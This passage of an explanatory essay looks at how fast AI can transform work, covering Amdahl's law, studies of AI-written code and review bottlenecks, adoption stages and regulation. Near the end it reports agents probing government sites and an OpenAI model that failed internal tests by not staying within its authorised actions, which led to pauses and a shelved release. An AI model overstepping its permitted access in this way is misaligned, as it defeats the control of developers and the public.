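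More compute does little to overcome intrinsic complexity, because small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system. Suppose the error in a forecast grows tenfold every three days. Measuring the starting conditions ten times as precisely extends the useful forecast by three days, and measuring them a thousand times as precisely extends it by only nine.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time. For example, it might develop experiments on cells that replace slower ones on animals. He also thinks a shortage of insight has held biology back more than people assume. Biologists knew about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

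He therefore makes the optimistic guess that powerful AI could make 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. But he is very sceptical that it could make 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow one another and each takes time.

Clinical trials may be less of an obstacle than they look. Amodei argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, so researchers need a huge trial to detect the benefit. The mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months. Trials of better drugs would therefore be faster, though a drug against ageing might still take decades to test.

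The economist Tyler Cowen agreed with much of Dario Amodei's essay but expected slower progress. In *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), he wrote that human imperfections and current institutional and legal constraints limit progress more than Amodei believes.

### When part of a job stays slow

If AI does a share f of a job s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

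1 / ((1 − f) + f / s).

Suppose AI speeds up 90 hours of a 100-hour job by a factor of 100. The other ten hours remain, so the job takes 10.9 hours, about nine times as fast as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and it also limits how much extra agents can speed up a project whose steps must be done in order.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 100 times as fast | AI is instant |
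|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold | 2-fold |
| 90% | 5.3-fold | 9.2-fold | 10-fold |
| 99% | 9.2-fold | 50-fold | 100-fold |

Once AI is fast, making it faster does little to shorten the whole task. In the 100-hour example, doubling the AI's speed again would raise the gain only from 9.2-fold to 9.6-fold, while halving the slow part to five hours would raise it to 17-fold. Genewein and colleagues note that tasks that still need people would become economic bottlenecks, increasing the pressure to automate them.

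The formula gives the time for a single job, but total output can grow much more than the speed of each job. If the ten slow hours are spent waiting for cells to grow, a laboratory with enough incubators can run hundreds of experiments at once. More equipment, which is a form of access, would then greatly raise output even though each experiment took almost as long as before. The extra equipment wouldn't help if each experiment depended on the result of the previous one.

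If one person does the ten hours of work, they can finish only four jobs in a 40-hour week. To finish more, the company has to hire more people or find a way to do without them.

### More code, but few extra releases

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

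The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Little changed when the company announced the target. Developers' output typically rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing until it had doubled after about nine months. The size of AI's effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using it and how much to use it. The main estimate by He and colleagues is a 1.5-fold increase.

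The extra work then reached the reviewers. The company's pull requests more than tripled, while the number of human reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. People also commented on far fewer pull requests.

The company thus avoided the bottleneck partly by having people do less of the reviewing. The share of changes it later had to undo didn't rise, which might mean that many human reviews had added little. But He and colleagues had no data on security flaws, service failures or how hard the code will be to maintain, so problems from reviewing less may appear later.

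This company was also unusually well suited to using AI. It set no limit on AI spending, and its monthly bill for Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. Much of its code was new, and adopting AI raised output by about 44% in projects started since 2022, compared with a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The researchers therefore consider their results an upper bound on what a typical company would achieve.

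*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the work further, to the finished product. It compared each of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share and manage code, with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

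| What they counted | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3-fold |
| Files changed | 3.9-fold |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8-fold |
| Pull requests | 2.5-fold |
| Projects worked on | 1.5-fold |
| Releases | 1.3-fold |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between these two inputs, a measure of how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, is 0.25. At an elasticity of zero, extra amounts of one input would be useless without more of the other, like left shoes without right ones.

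A simplified version of the model makes the effect easier to see. Let C be the code that arrives at a stage, H the human effort there and Y the stage's output, with all three starting at 1. If code and effort matter equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. Beyond that doubling, more compute for writing code would add little until people worked faster or AI took over some of their work at the later stages.

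Human effort may not explain the whole pattern. AI often writes longer code than a person would for the same purpose, so the 17-fold increase in lines exaggerates how much more work developers did. A release can also contain more improvements than before, in which case the 30% figure understates the gain. The study relies mostly on public projects, so it provides little evidence about software that companies write for their own use.

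New apps also need users. Demirer and colleagues found that new apps had been appearing at a higher rate since mid-2025 in most of the four online stores they examined, including Apple's and Google's. But total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four stores. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. Better programming also can't increase the number of hours people have each day to spend on apps.

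### From new ability to reorganised work

Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of delay throughout the economy. In his July 2026 keynote, which AI as Normal Technology published, Narayanan divided the path from a technical advance to its full economic effect into four stages. First, models gain new abilities. Second, companies build products, such as coding agents, that make those abilities useful. Third, early users learn to work with the products. Fourth, organisations, jobs and laws adapt. Narayanan thinks this last stage takes decades and has barely started even in software.

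His main example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all the machines through gears and belts. At first, owners replaced only the engine with an electric one, which brought little benefit. The large gains came when they used electricity's portability to rearrange the factory around the assembly line. They also had to change how they trained and hired workers, and the whole process took 40 years.

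Some of these changes need many organisations to act together. In their guide to the original essay, also from AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite its obvious drawbacks. A more capable AI model wouldn't by itself get airlines, airports and governments to agree on a replacement.

Other delays can end quickly. According to the guide, hardly anyone used OpenAI's reasoning models almost a year after their release. Use rose dramatically after GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to reason. That product change was enough, without users having to reorganise anything.

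*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, half of all firms would be using it in about five years, or about three if growth speeds up, as it often does in the early years of a technology. The figure counts a small shop the same as a bank with 100,000 staff, and a firm may count as using AI even if only one employee uses it occasionally.

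McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Narayanan's framework predicts this, since companies would use AI for some time before they learned to profit from it. The result could also mean that the agents weren't yet very good.

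Individual workers don't always wait for their employers. In a survey of 1,106 employed Americans by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, published in August 2026, one in five said AI now did work they had once given to a colleague or contractor.

### Is the dispute about ability or use?

The simplest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that the claim concerns what AI could do. If an agent can do a company's accounts reliably, it has the ability even if the company takes ten years to decide whether to use it. Narayanan himself takes seriously the possibility that AI will automate most cognitive labour, according to the abstract of his May talk at Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). He thinks the real bottlenecks come after the technology works. Someone could therefore accept Musk's forecast for the end of 2027 and still expect most offices to work much as they do now in 2030.

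Another reply is that AI workers may spread much faster than electric machinery did. An agent can use a company's existing email and software, so the company doesn't need a new building. Dwarkesh Podcast's *What fully automated firms will look like* argues that hiring and training hold firms back today, but that a firm could copy a good AI worker as often as it liked. New firms could also organise themselves around AI from the start and take business from older ones.

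Evidence from the company that He and colleagues studied gives this reply some support. The share of its pull requests labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90% within a year of the announcement. The company had also begun to rebuild its review process around AI, which looks like an early form of the adaptation that Narayanan expects to take decades. But this was an enthusiastic software company whose managers pushed hard for the change, and a hospital couldn't drop a quarter of its human checks so easily.

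The Dwarkesh Podcast essay also assumes AI that can do basically anything a person can, so it argues about what would follow if the claim were true and gives no reason to believe it. The same is true of *AI is Not Normal Technology*, in which oliviahelens argues that a gradual start doesn't prove AI will keep spreading like earlier technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor do disagree with proponents about some abilities. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Claude's success at raising donations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment is only weak evidence against the second prediction, because giving away part of a £1 bonus is a very small sacrifice.

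Slow adoption could also make AI improve more slowly. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* asks in its subtitle, "What if AGI Can't Be Developed in an Ivory Tower?" If agents can learn purchasing only by making real purchases, they won't become good at it until companies let them buy things. Companies' caution would then delay both the use of agents and their improvement.

Slow adaptation can't explain AI's failures where people want to use it and have already given it what it needs. OpenAI's researchers are keen to use agents and have easy access to them, yet in October the agents completed only 35% of their four- to eight-hour tasks without help. In the accounting tests, agents had all the files and software but made too many mistakes to close the books.

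Most firms use AI for much less than current models can do. Only about a fifth of US firms were using AI in 2026, although cheap models could already translate documents or draft routine letters for nearly all of them. The stronger versions of the claim concern tasks AI still does badly, so for them ability remains a more important question than adoption. Adoption will become a larger part of the dispute as agents start to pass tests like the accounting one.

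### Pauses, shelved models and the law

Developers can also limit AI on purpose, as OpenAI did repeatedly in 2026. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the company's reinforcement learning and a delay of its largest planned training run until 28 August. In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training its most capable models and said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026).

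OpenAI also dropped a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). None of these delays came from a shortage of compute or access. But by November outside testers were already publishing results for the next version, GPT-6.2, so dropping the release probably delayed OpenAI's progress by only weeks or months.

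It is hard for one company to sustain a longer pause while its competitors carry on. In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). In September, Amodei tried to solve this problem by calling for the industry to slow down together.

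By early October, governments had done little to require such a slowdown. Six large technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on 29 September that provides for internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. The American order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June was much more forceful, but it lasted less than three weeks.

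New laws are also taking effect slowly. The European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as selecting job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). New York's law on the most advanced models takes effect in January 2027, as Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Neither seems likely to stop agents from doing most office work in 2027.

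Liability may limit everyday use more than these laws do. Suppose an agent prepares tax returns for an accounting firm, and 1% of them contain a mistake that costs the firm $50,000. The expected loss is $500 per return. If an accountant can catch nine in ten mistakes for $150 a return, the check prevents an average of $450 in losses, so the firm will keep paying for it. If a model makes such mistakes in only 0.1% of returns, the same check prevents an average of $45 in losses, and the firm would be better off without it.
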